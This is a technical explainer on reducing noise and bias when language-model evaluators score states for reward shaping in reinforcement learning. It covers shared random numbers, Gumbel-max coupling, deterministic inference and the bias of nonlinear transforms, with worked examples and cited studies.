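The read-out gives the evaluator's average score, which still includes its persistent error. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) collected score distributions from six small models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. They found that expected scores agreed with human ratings better than the most probable scores did in most of their usable runs. Each of the five scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best for at least one combination of model and dataset.

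Their main system combines the distributions of all six models, with weights that depend on the example. They also trained versions with restricted inputs. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 with only the most probable scores, 0.31 with only the expected scores and 0.37 with both. The expected score therefore leaves out useful information. For example, if the possible scores are 1, 2 and 3, an evaluator split evenly between 1 and 3 has the same expected score as one that is certain of 2.

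Liu and colleagues computed the models' errors from expected scores, which contain no final-token noise, but the errors still had an average correlation of 0.78. By the formula for correlated errors, six such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In translation scored from 1 to 5, the best single model reached a correlation of 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.04 for the learned combination of the models' distributions and 0.00 for an equally weighted one. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of −0.15, so its scores tended to rise as human ratings fell. In dialogue, the learned combination also did worse than the best single model on both scales tested.

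A model's bias toward certain numbers is one source of persistent error. On a 99-point scale, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five about 18 times the probability of a number next to it. This bias is the same for every state, but it doesn't simply cancel in the shaping reward as a constant offset would. Suppose progress should raise the probability of a 5 from 0.5 to 0.6, with the remaining probability on 4, and the bias multiplies the odds of a 4 by nine. The probability of a 5 then rises only from 0.10 to 0.14, and the agent receives less than half of the reward it should.

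*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this preference by asking the model for random numbers. Numbers that come up too often get a lower weight when the model scores real items, and labeled examples are used to tune the strength of the correction. When Llama-3.1-8B rated how similar two sentences are, the correction raised the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings from 0.07 to 0.47. The average over five models rose from 0.62 to 0.72. When the models rated how helpful an answer is, the average barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.14, so a preference for certain numbers was probably not the main source of error there.

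## How can successive states be scored with the same randomness?

Reading the score from token probabilities doesn't remove the noise from the evaluator's written reasoning, and averaging out that noise takes many texts per state. Another approach, which statisticians call common random numbers, leaves the noise in each score but makes it similar in the two scores that the program subtracts. If the noise lowers one state's score, it should also lower the other's, so that the error cancels in the shaping reward.

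### The variance of a difference with shared draws

Write a raw score as h(s, u), where u stands for all the random draws behind it, such as the sampler's random numbers or a randomly chosen prompt wording. Averaging h(s, u) over u gives the expected score φ(s). With common random numbers, the program scores both states with the same u:

F = γh(s′, u) − h(s, u).

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If both scores have variance σ² and their errors have correlation ρ, then

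Var(F) = γ²σ² + σ² − 2γρσ² = σ²(1 + γ² − 2γρ).

Sharing the draws does not change the distribution of each score taken alone, so it adds no bias, and the mean of F is still γφ(s′) − φ(s).

At γ = 1 the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for independent scores, so sharing reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8 in the running example, one pair of scores gives the right sign 68% of the time instead of 58%. To reach 95%, the program needs about 13 scores per state instead of 61. It must draw a new u for each pair of scores that it averages.

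Sharing the randomness can also increase the noise. Suppose u is a randomly chosen rubric, and some rubrics stress keeping the robot's gripper free while others stress holding the cup. A rubric of the first kind raises the score before the grasp and lowers it afterward, so the errors are negatively correlated. At ρ = −0.5 the program would need 91 scores per state. An engineer can check for this by scoring one pair of successive states with 50 different values of u and computing the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05.

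In one common setting, the correlation can't be negative. In *CORD*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) train a small network to choose the order in which a language model fills in the blanks of an answer. They draw several ordering rules for the same prompt and use the same token-sampling noise for all of them. Let m(u) be the reward under noise u, averaged over the rules the network might draw. They prove that sharing u lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 2Var(m(u)), which is never below zero. The proof requires both rules to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a particular pair such as two successive states.

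### PEGASUS and TRPO

In reinforcement learning, the technique goes back at least to *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000). Ng and Jordan wanted to compare many policies in a simulator, where luck can make a worse policy look better. Their simulator has no random-number generator, so the program must supply the numbers. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the simulator takes a number p between 0 and 1 and returns the first state when p is at most 1/3. The program draws a few scenarios in advance, each a starting state with a list of such numbers, and tries every policy on all of them. The estimated value is then a deterministic function of the policy, which standard optimization methods can maximize.

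Ng and Jordan tested this on the bicycle simulator in which Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had ridden in circles. With 30 scenarios, ten training runs produced policies that reached a goal one kilometer away after median rides of 0.995 to 1.07 km. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported about 7 km. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared randomness, because Ng and Jordan's agent also had continuous actions, a different kind of policy and a shaping reward that penalized moving away from the goal.

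Another of their experiments, more relevant to evaluators, used a small grid where moves go in a random direction 20% of the time. They scrambled each random number differently for every state and action. The probabilities stayed the same, but the method found slightly worse policies. Shared random numbers help only if the same number has a similar effect in similar situations.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), used shared randomness to compare actions. In one version of their method, the simulator is returned to a state it has visited, and several actions are tried from there. Each simulation uses the same sequence of random numbers, which they say can greatly reduce the variance of the differences between actions. VinePPO branches in a similar way, but the version described earlier samples each continuation independently.

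### How long to keep the same draws

The formula for Var(F) concerns a single step. Over an episode, the result depends on when the program draws a new u.

The simplest choice is to use one u for the whole episode. The potential is then h(·, u), an ordinary function of the state, so the shaping rewards telescope exactly to −h(s₀, u). The program computes only one score per state. It draws a new u for each episode, so the errors average out over training.

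The program could instead draw a new u for each transition, but it would then have to score every intermediate state twice, once with the u for the transition into it and once with the u for the transition out of it. *Sample complexity and scalability of adaptive-sampling trust-region methods for zeroth-order stochastic optimization* (2026) describes the same requirement in search algorithms that compare a current point with a candidate. Pairing an old estimate of the current point with a new estimate of the candidate breaks the correlation between the two estimates, so the algorithm must evaluate the current point again.

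Double scoring also stops the returns from telescoping. At γ = 1, each of the first T − 1 steps adds an independent error of variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the last step adds one of variance σ². The table compares the schemes when the errors of any two states in an episode have correlation ρ = 0.8. The last column is for 50 steps, and λ is the parameter of generalized advantage estimation.

| Scheme | Calls per step | Noise at λ = 0 | Noise at λ = 0.95 | Noise in the full return |
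|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reused draw per state, not shared | 1 | 2σ² | 1.03σ² | σ² |
| New u for each transition | 2 | 0.4σ² | 4.1σ² | 20.6σ² |
| One u for each episode | 1 | 0.4σ² | 0.21σ² | σ² |

With a new u for each transition, the noise in the advantage estimate has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/(1 − λ²). Reusing each state's score, without sharing randomness, gives 2σ²/(1 + λ), so per-transition sharing is better only if ρ exceeds λ. It also doubles the number of calls, and at the common setting of λ = 0.95 it usually makes the estimate noisier.

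One u per episode is best in every column, but the figure of 0.21σ² holds only if distant states are as strongly correlated as neighbors. At λ = 0.95, the estimate compares a state with a weighted average of many later ones. If the correlation falls from 0.8 at one step to 0.64 at two, 0.51 at three and so on, the noise is 0.86σ², which is little better than no sharing. Adding the state's own score back to the estimate, as described earlier, reduces the noise at this setting to 0.026σ². The two methods don't combine well, because adding the score back removes one of the two errors that would have canceled. Shared draws are therefore most useful to one-step learners such as Q-learning. In the running example, such a learner would need about 18 estimates instead of 89 to tell a step from standing still.

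An engineer could also keep one u for the whole training run. *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms* (2024) defines common random numbers for optimization this way, using the same draws at every point the algorithm visits. In shaping, this fixes both the potential and its errors, much as storing every score permanently would. At ρ = 0.8, about 32% of the forward steps in the running example would have the wrong sign on every visit, compared with 42% for stored independent scores.

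Ng and Jordan give an extreme example of such frozen errors, a task with infinitely many actions, all worth zero. For any finite set of scenarios, some action appears to be worth 1, and an optimizer would choose it. Frozen shaping errors are less dangerous, because the 1999 theorem still guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### Sharing the sampler's noise

A language model's sampler can use the same random numbers for two different prompts. One standard method, the Gumbel-max trick, gives each token t in the vocabulary a random number G_t = −log(−log U_t), where U_t is uniform between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the highest value of

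log p_t + G_t.

This picks each token with exactly its probability p_t. To couple two texts, the program draws a new set of G values for each position and uses that set in both texts.

Suppose the evaluator gives "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.5 each in one state, and 0.4 and 0.6 in the next. Let the random numbers be 0.9 for "4" and 0.6 for "5" in both states. In the first state, the totals are −0.69 + 0.9 = 0.21 for "4" and −0.69 + 0.6 = −0.09 for "5", so the score is 4. In the second, they are −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02 for "4" and −0.51 + 0.6 = 0.09 for "5", so the score is 5. The next table gives the chance of each outcome over all possible draws.

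| Outcome | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Second state scores higher | 30% | 10% |
| Same score | 50% | 90% |
| Second state scores lower | 20% | 0% |

The average gain is 0.1 whether the two states are scored with independent or shared randomness. Sharing the randomness reduces the variance of the difference from 0.49 to 0.09, which corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.82 between the scores, and a forward step is never penalized.

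With more than two possible scores, the Gumbel-max trick ignores their order because it treats "3" and "5" as mere labels. Inverse-distribution sampling takes the order into account. The program draws one number u between 0 and 1 for both states. For each state, it adds up the probabilities from the lowest score upward and returns the first score at which the sum reaches u, so a high u gives a high score in both. No other way of pairing the draws gives a higher correlation without changing the distribution of either score.

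In the five-point example from the previous section, where the expected gain was 0.14, the two states' scores have a correlation of 0.83 with shared Gumbel noise and 0.91 with inverse-distribution sampling. The Gumbel scores differ in only 9.5% of draws, but sometimes by as much as four points and occasionally in the wrong direction. The inverse-distribution scores differ in 13.7% of draws, always by one point and always upward, so 21 shared pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one gain, compared with about 185 independent scores per state.

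Sharing randomness also reduces the extra scoring that a task with many small steps requires. When the gain per step falls from 0.3 to 0.1, independent scoring needs about nine times as many scores per state. If the errors changed smoothly from one state to the next, the noise in the difference would shrink along with the gain, and 13 pairs would still be enough. When scores jump by whole points, the variance of their difference shrinks in proportion to the gain, so the 13 pairs become about 37.

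When the score is a single token and the evaluator writes nothing before it, the read-out gives the expected score exactly, so sharing randomness is unnecessary. Sharing it can help when the evaluator reasons before scoring.

### A test on pairs of models

The most thorough test of shared token noise compares language models with each other. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give two models the same prompt and the same noise at every position. When the models share a vocabulary, this requires only running both with the same random seed, because PyTorch, the software library behind many models, already uses the Gumbel-max trick in its default sampler.

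If R and R′ are the two models' scores on a prompt, then

Var(R − R′ with separate noise) = Var(R − R′ with shared noise) + 2Cov(R, R′ with shared noise).

This is the formula for Var(F) at γ = 1. Sharing randomness therefore reduces the variance whenever the models tend to be right under the same draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this always happens if there are only two possible answer tokens and both models give each a positive probability. With more possible answers, their proof requires a single correct token, Gumbel-max sampling and sufficiently similar models.

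The experiments used three Llama models with roughly 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds. On college computer science, comparing the two smaller models to within an error of about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. For the most similar models, the saving reached 75%. Under the formula, the share of samples saved equals ρ when γ = 1, so these savings correspond to correlations of about 0.4 and 0.75. When two models were very different, the correlation was essentially zero and sharing noise made no difference.

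Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that sharing noise changes win rates. The six models answered 500 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o picked the better of each pair of answers or declared a tie. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to rank. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original model alone ranked first. Shared noise often made the two models' answers alike, so GPT-4o declared 24% more ties between them.

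Sharing noise can even reverse the order of the models. In one of their constructed examples with three models and two prompts, separate noise puts the third model first and the first model last, while shared noise puts the first model first. The order can change because a win depends only on which score is higher. Sharing noise preserves the average difference between scores but changes how often that difference is positive.

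A program that turned shared-noise scores into preferences for training a potential would have the same problem. In the two-token example, the second state wins 60% of the untied comparisons with separate noise and 100% with shared noise. A Bradley–Terry network trained on the shared-noise comparisons would exaggerate a small gain. The program should use the score differences instead.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran different models on the same prompt, whereas in shaping one model reads descriptions of two different states. The mathematics is the same, and neighboring states may well produce more similar token probabilities than different models do. But no published study seems to have measured ρ for one evaluator on successive states, so applying the savings to shaping is an inference.

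### Why the correlation fades in long texts

Two texts sampled with shared noise stay identical only until sampling produces a different token in each. If the chance of this is 1% at each position, the texts have a 37% chance of still being identical after 100 tokens and a 5% chance after 300.

After that point, the noise at each position is still the same, but its effect differs. If one text has an extra word, a draw that favors "stuck" at position 57 may fall in the middle of a sentence about the drawer in one text and at the start of a sentence about the cup in the other. This resembles the scrambled random numbers in PEGASUS. Even tiny changes can make two texts diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead a reasoning model into a different chain of thought. The difference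 between captions of two different states changes the probabilities far more than rounding does.

In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit remains in long texts. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three later versions from its training, using open-ended prompts and answers of up to 768 tokens. Sharing the noise token by token reduced the standard error of the measured improvements to 0.83 to 0.88 times that of independent sampling, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.23 to 0.32. With ρ = 0.3 in the running example, the program would still need 43 scores per state.

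A different coupling worked better. Zhang and colleagues first draw a complete answer from the original model. The updated model keeps this answer with probability min(1, p′/p), where p and p′ are the probabilities that the original and updated models assign to the whole text. Otherwise, the program draws a new answer from those to which the updated model assigns a higher probability than the original does. Each model's answers still follow that model's own distribution, and the two answers are identical as often as possible. The standard error fell to between 0.72 and 0.77 times that of independent sampling, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.49. The judge's score for each answer was stored and reused, so these figures reflect only noise in the answers. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) uses a related coupling for programs that choose actions, so that two programs can share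 one reward measurement when they choose the same action.

An evaluator could reuse its reasoning in the same way. When the state changes, it would keep the text it wrote for the old state if that text is about as probable given the new state, and otherwise write a new one. Each state still needs only one score, so the returns telescope. But if the evaluator has written that the drawer is open three centimeters, that text becomes very improbable once the drawer is open five, so the evaluator would have to write mostly about things that don't change at every step.

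Having the evaluator fill in a fixed form may help more. If the form has a few short fields, such as the position of the gripper and any obstacle, the program can restart the shared noise at the beginning of each field, so that an extra word in one field doesn't shift the noise in the next.

### One rubric for both states

An engineer can share randomness without changing the sampler by drawing one prompt wording, one set of worked examples or one model-written rubric and using it for every state in the episode. This works with commercial models that return only text.

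The error from the wording has two parts:

h(s, w) − φ(s) = a(w) + b(s, w),

where w is the wording, a(w) is how generous it is on average, and b(s, w) is its particular effect on state s. The first part cancels in the shaping reward at γ = 1. If b is independent from one state to the next, then ρ is the share of the variance that comes from a. A random choice between a strict and a lenient wording would give a high correlation, while a choice between rubrics that value different subgoals might not. Independent sampling noise in the scores would lower the correlation further.

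Keeping one wording for the whole training run would also remove this noise, but any bias in the wording would remain. When Jeung and colleagues reworded the goals of robot tasks, they found that this bias can be large. Drawing a new wording for each episode averages over such biases and still cancels a(w) within each episode. The World Potential Model instead uses a single list of milestones, which is in effect one rubric for the whole task.

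### Scoring both states in one prompt

The evaluator could also receive both states at once and score them in a single answer. Both scores then follow from the same reasoning, and the evaluator can look directly for what changed. This probably gives the strongest correlation.

However, a state's score now depends on its partner. The program scores each intermediate state twice, once beside its predecessor and once beside its successor, and the two scores may have different means. If so, the cancellation fails even on average. Suppose the evaluator exaggerates small changes more than large ones, reporting a true gain of 0.3 as 0.5 and a true loss of 0.9 as 1.0. An agent that takes three small steps forward and one large step back returns to where it started but receives a shaping reward of 3 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 per loop. Neither averaging nor swapping the order of the states would fix this.

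Scoring the whole episode in one prompt gives each state a single score, so the shaping rewards telescope to −X₀, where X₀ is the starting state's score. But the prompt that produces X₀ includes everything the agent did afterwards, so the agent can raise its return by reaching states that lower X₀. The 2012 theorem does not cover this case, because it requires each potential to be available when the transition happens.

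A safer design shows the evaluator the previous state with the score it already received, and asks only for a score for the new state. Each score then depends only on the past, and the program uses the same score when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, so the theorem applies. If the evaluator anchors on the previous score, an early error carries over to later scores and mostly cancels in the differences between successive scores. Alternatively, the program can fit a network to the joint judgments, as Müller and Kudenko do with preferences. The network gives each state one number, regardless of which other state the evaluator saw beside it.

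### Why the same seed can give a different output

A random seed fixes the sampler's random numbers but not the token probabilities, which rounding can shift as the server's load changes. Thinking Machines explains that a chip processing few requests at once may split a long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, but may not do so when it has many requests. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which can change the rounded result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Repeating exactly the same batch of requests gives the same result, but a user can't control what other users send.

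*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 1,319 school mathematics problems, always taking the most probable token and changing only the load. Across three load levels, the text of the solution changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for another, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Rounding often changes the reasoning but seldom the result, at least on problems that these models solve about 94% of the time. A score that depends on a close judgment might change more often.

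The remedy is batch invariance, which means a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. In September 2025, Thinking Machines released code that always adds the numbers for a request in the same order. According to Willison, the code ran the model Qwen3-8B deterministically. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on the same idea.

These modes are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the batch-invariant matrix multiplication ran 63% slower than the standard one, and that throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch needed determinism. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard serving, with the largest slowdowns on overloaded servers.

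Newer methods add much less time. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but stop the server from switching between them as the batch changes, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, which adds between 5.4% and 6.9% to the standard time. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the shape constant, by padding batches.

Determinism may still depend on how other users sample. Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method, but stayed the same when every request sampled with a temperature. A fixed seed guarantees even less on commercial services, as Dalerci and colleagues showed by scoring repeatedly with GPT-4o Mini.

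Most shaping programs don't need exact reproducibility. If the program stores each score until the agent leaves the state, a change in rounding can lower ρ but can't stop the shaping rewards from telescoping. A program that keeps one u for all of training should also store the scores, because recomputing them from the seed could give a different potential when the server is busier.

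## What bias appears when a nonlinear function is applied to a noisy score?

The shaping formula only scales and subtracts scores, so noise that averages zero leaves the mean of the shaping reward unchanged. Many programs also pass scores through a sigmoid, a logarithm or a cut-off, and the same noise then shifts the mean. Suppose an evaluator scores a state 2 or 8 with equal probability, and the program uses the natural logarithm of the score as the potential. The expected score is 5, and log 5 is 1.61. But log 2 and log 8 average 1.39, which is log 4, so the state's average potential matches a score of 4 instead of 5. Averaging a thousand such potentials would not remove this bias, because the result would still be close to 1.39.

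The harm depends on what the program transforms. If it transforms each state's score in the same way on every visit, shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but if it transforms the difference between two scores, the agent may be able to collect reward from noise alone.

### The size of the bias

Let g be the transform and X̄ the average of K independent scores of a state. Near the expected score φ, a second-order expansion gives

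g(X̄) ≈ g(φ) + g′(φ)(X̄ − φ) + ½g″(φ)(X̄ − φ)².

Now average over the sampling noise. The middle term disappears because the error X̄ − φ averages zero, and the squared error averages σ²/K. The bias is therefore

E[g(X̄)] − g(φ) ≈ g″(φ)σ²/(2K).

Applying a function that bends downward, such as the logarithm, to a noisy score gives a result that is too low on average. The result is too high on average if the function bends upward, and unbiased if the function is linear.

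The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At a score of 2 it equals 0.881, and its second derivative is −0.080. With σ = 1, the formula gives a bias of −0.040 for one score and −0.010 for the average of four scores. The exact values for normal noise are −0.036 and −0.010. At a score of −2 the bias has the same size and the opposite sign, so in both cases noise moves the expected output toward ½.

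The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K, faster than the noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. With one score, the sigmoid's output at 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.12, more than three times the bias, so the bias is hard to notice in single rewards. But when a learner averages over hundreds of visits, most of the noise averages out and the bias is not reduced.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this bias in *LLaDA 1.5* when training a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The log-likelihood of an answer under such a model has to be estimated by sampling. Their training loss takes the log-sigmoid of a score built from four of these estimates, so the loss is biased even though the score is not. They prove that the size of the bias is at most the standard deviation of the score. The second derivative of the log-sigmoid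 never exceeds ¼ in size, so the bias is also at most one eighth of the variance, which is a tighter bound when the noise is moderate. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the tighter bound is 0.005 instead of 0.2.

Their remedies are to draw more samples, spread them over different noise levels of the diffusion process, and use the same draws for the model and its reference model. They call the last step antithetic sampling. That name usually refers to negatively correlated draws, but here it means the method described above as common random numbers. Sharing the draws reduces the variance of the score, which also reduces the bias of the loss.

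Zero-mean noise added after the transform leaves the expected reward unchanged. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately add such noise to rewards that take only a few values, and report that training then matches ordinary GRPO in about a tenth as many steps. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is a nonlinear function of them. Added noise increases that divisor and so tends to shrink the credit for real differences. The same effect occurs in programs that normalize shaping rewards this way.

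### The logarithm of a success rate

The formula assumes that the noise is small compared with the distance over which g's curvature changes noticeably. This is often false for logarithms of counts. Suppose a program estimates a state's chance of success θ from ten trials and uses the logarithm of the estimate as the potential. With θ = 0.1, the true value is −2.30 and the formula predicts a bias of −0.45. But all ten trials fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the mean of the estimated potential is also minus infinity.

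A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. The average then becomes −2.21, only 0.09 too high. Adding a whole success and a whole failure gives −1.90, which is 0.40 too high. The fix works poorly when success is rare. At θ = 0.01, the half-count version averages −2.98, while the true value is −4.61. An agent that moves from a state with θ = 0.01 to one with θ = 0.1 should gain 2.30, but receives only 0.77 on average. Early in training, success is this rare in most states.

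There is also an unbiased estimate that costs the same on average in this example. Keep running trials until the first success. If it comes on trial n, return

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

or zero if n = 1. The first k trials all fail with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, so the mean of this estimate is −Σ(1 − θ)ᵏ/k, which is the Taylor series of log θ. At θ = 0.1 it takes ten trials on average and has a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.69 for the half-count version. At θ = 0.01 it takes a hundred trials, and in a state from which success is impossible it never stops.

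### Likelihood potentials

TIPS, the search-training system of Xie and colleagues, uses a logarithm without meeting this problem. A search agent answers a question over several turns, each consisting of some reasoning, a search query and the results. The potential of the text S so far is

Φ(S) = log Σ p(A | S),

where p is the probability that a frozen teacher model gives to an answer and the sum runs over all acceptable answers. The program multiplies each turn's change in Φ by a constant α. It computes p directly from the teacher's token probabilities, as in the read-out, so no sampling noise enters the logarithm. Sampling ten answers from the teacher and counting the correct ones would often give log 0.

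On seven question-answering benchmarks, TIPS raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average share of exactly correct answers to 41.7%, from 37.3% with ordinary PPO. On MuSiQue, where questions require several linked facts, the share rose from 8.9% to 17.1%. In related designs, *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* rewards each turn by the gain in confidence in the correct answer, and *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search step by its information gain. *IG-Search* provides a training signal even when every attempt at a question fails.

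A potential without sampling noise can still be wrong. Xie and colleagues show an example of a good search that returned the right answer but received a negative reward, and suggest that this may be noise. Since the teacher is frozen and its probabilities are exact, this would be a persistent error that repeating the calculation would reproduce, apart from rounding. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of teacher. When they replaced their teacher, a recent copy of the agent's own model, with Llama 3.1 8B, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 29.0%, well below its accuracy when trained without shaping.

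The order of operations matters even without sampling noise. The pseudocode in their cost analysis averages the log-probabilities of the acceptable answers, whereas the formula takes the logarithm of their summed probability. Suppose the teacher gives one phrasing of the answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0001. If a turn raises the second to 0.001 and leaves the first unchanged, the formula gives a gain of 0.002, while the pseudocode gives 1.15. Both versions are valid potentials because they are functions of the text, but the pseudocode rewards the agent for making a rare phrasing slightly less rare.

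The invariance proof for TIPS requires γ = 1 and a final potential of zero. The program has to set the final potential to zero itself. Xie and colleagues write that subtracting a constant from Φ can always achieve this, but final texts differ in how likely they make the right answer, so one constant cannot work for all of them. If the final potential is not zero, the agent also earns αΦ for the final text, which can change the best policy. This extra reward may explain part of the improvement, because the experiments used γ = λ = 1, where properly terminated shaping rewards telescope completely and leave only a baseline.

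### Sigmoids and votes in VLM-PBRS

Müller and Kudenko rescale their network's learned score r(s) by taking its sigmoid and multiplying the result by 0.9, which keeps the shaped reward for reaching the goal positive. The sigmoid adds no bias from sampling noise because r(s) doesn't change between training rounds. The program recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each round, so both potentials in a reward come from the same network.

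The sigmoid flattens differences at the ends of the scale. Raising the learned score from 0 to 1 increases the potential by 0.21, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases it by only 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for the second increase is about 0.001, so an agent close to the goal gets almost no guidance if the network's scores are that high.

The learned scores contain another nonlinear transform, because the Bradley–Terry gap between two states is the log-odds of the vote share c, log(c/(1 − c)). If the evaluator favors the second state with probability 0.8, the correct gap is 1.39. But the log-odds are infinite whenever the votes are unanimous, which happens about 33% of the time with five independent votes per pair and always with one.

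Training one network on many pairs avoids this bias because the loss is linear in the votes, so its average over random votes equals the loss for the true probability. The network therefore averages votes from similar pairs before converting them to log-odds. Label errors shrink the potential because they move that average closer to 50%. If a pair has one correct order and labels are right 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap for that pair is 0.41, compared with 2.20 at 90%. Müller and Kudenko note that contradictory labels compress the scores, and consider this harmless because the order of the shaping rewards matters more than their size.

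They also tried an absolute-error loss, which earlier work had recommended for noisy labels. For a single pair, this loss is smallest when the model assigns the majority verdict a probability of 1, so it does not compress the gap. The two losses performed about the same on four robot tasks.

### Transforming each state's potential

Suppose a program transforms the average of K scores and uses the result as the potential. If it keeps this value until the agent leaves the state, the shaping rewards telescope as before and the 2012 theorem applies. If it scores the state again on departure, with the same K and the same noise, both values have the mean

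ψ(s) = E[g(X̄)].

ψ(s) depends only on the state, so shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as it does with separate draws of an untransformed score, even though ψ(s) differs from g(φ(s)).

The bias can still make the guidance worse, especially if some states have noisier scores than others. A state with an expected score of 2.0 and no noise has a sigmoid potential of 0.88. A better state, with an expected score of 2.2 but a standard deviation of 2, has an average potential of only 0.80. The shaping reward therefore discourages the agent from moving to the better state, only because its score is noisier. When expected scores are below zero, the bias reverses and noise makes the average potential too high.

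The final potential must be zero after the transform, a rule that Grześ's counterexample illustrates. A program that sets the final score to zero and then applies the sigmoid breaks this rule, because the sigmoid of zero is ½. VLM-PBRS sets the potential itself to zero.

Invariance also fails if the program scores a state twice with a different K each time. Suppose it uses one score when the agent arrives and averages four before the agent leaves, perhaps because it has more time while the agent is choosing an action. In the sigmoid example with γ = 1, if the state's score is 2, the program adds 0.036 too little on arrival and subtracts 0.010 too little on departure, so each visit lowers the agent's total reward by about 0.03. At a score of −2, each visit raises the total by about 0.03 instead, and about 38 visits to such a poor state would add as much as a goal reward of 1.

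Storing the first value until departure removes the problem. If that isn't possible, the program can transform each raw score before averaging. The average then has expected value E[g(X)] for any K, so the expected potential is the same at arrival and departure. With four scores, the potential's bias relative to g(φ) is −0.036 instead of −0.010, but consistency matters more than accuracy for policy invariance.

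#### Choosing K from the scores

Even a plain average can be biased if the program decides how many scores to request after seeing the first few, as the faster version of ForkGRPO does with continuations. Suppose an evaluator answers yes with probability 0.1. The program requests two answers, stops if they agree, and otherwise requests two more. Two yeses occur 1% of the time and give an average of 1. The first two answers differ 18% of the time, and the expected average of all four is then 0.3. Two noes give 0. The overall mean is 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.064, well below 0.1.

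If the program follows the same rule whenever it scores a state, this bias depends only on the state, and the potential is still valid. Stopping sampling once the sign of a score difference looks clear is riskier, because each state's mean score then depends on which neighbor the program compared it with. A state's mean score on arrival may therefore differ from its mean score on departure. One solution is to use the first few scores only to choose K, and then average K new ones.

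### Transforming the difference

Rewarding an agent for progress while ignoring apparent setbacks, which may only be noise, brings back the bicycle problem. Noise makes the problem much worse, because the agent can then earn reward without making any real progress.

If two states are equally good and γ = 1, the difference between their scores averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ√2. If the noise is normally distributed, the positive part of that difference averages the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.56σ. An agent that moves back and forth between the two states collects this average on every step. Keeping the score drawn on arrival until the agent leaves the state does not reduce the average, because each difference still has the same distribution.

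| Scoring method | Standard deviation of the difference | Average reward per step | Total over 100 steps, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per state | 1.41σ | 0.56σ | 56 |
| Average of 10 scores | 0.45σ | 0.18σ | 18 |
| Shared randomness, ρ = 0.8 | 0.63σ | 0.25σ | 25 |
| Both | 0.20σ | 0.08σ | 8 |

In the running example, where each step forward is worth 0.3, the average shaping reward is 0.73 for a step forward and 0.43 for a step back. Going straight to the goal in 33 steps earns about 24 points of shaping reward, while walking back and forth for 100 steps earns about 58. Unless the task reward for reaching the goal is at least 34 points, the agent earns more by walking back and forth.

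Xie and colleagues tested a related rule, a "history-max" version of TIPS that gives a reward only when the potential exceeds its highest value so far in the episode. It scored 35.2%, while the standard reward scored 40.9% in the same comparison and PPO without shaping scored 37.3%. They attribute the lower score to the loss of informative negative rewards.

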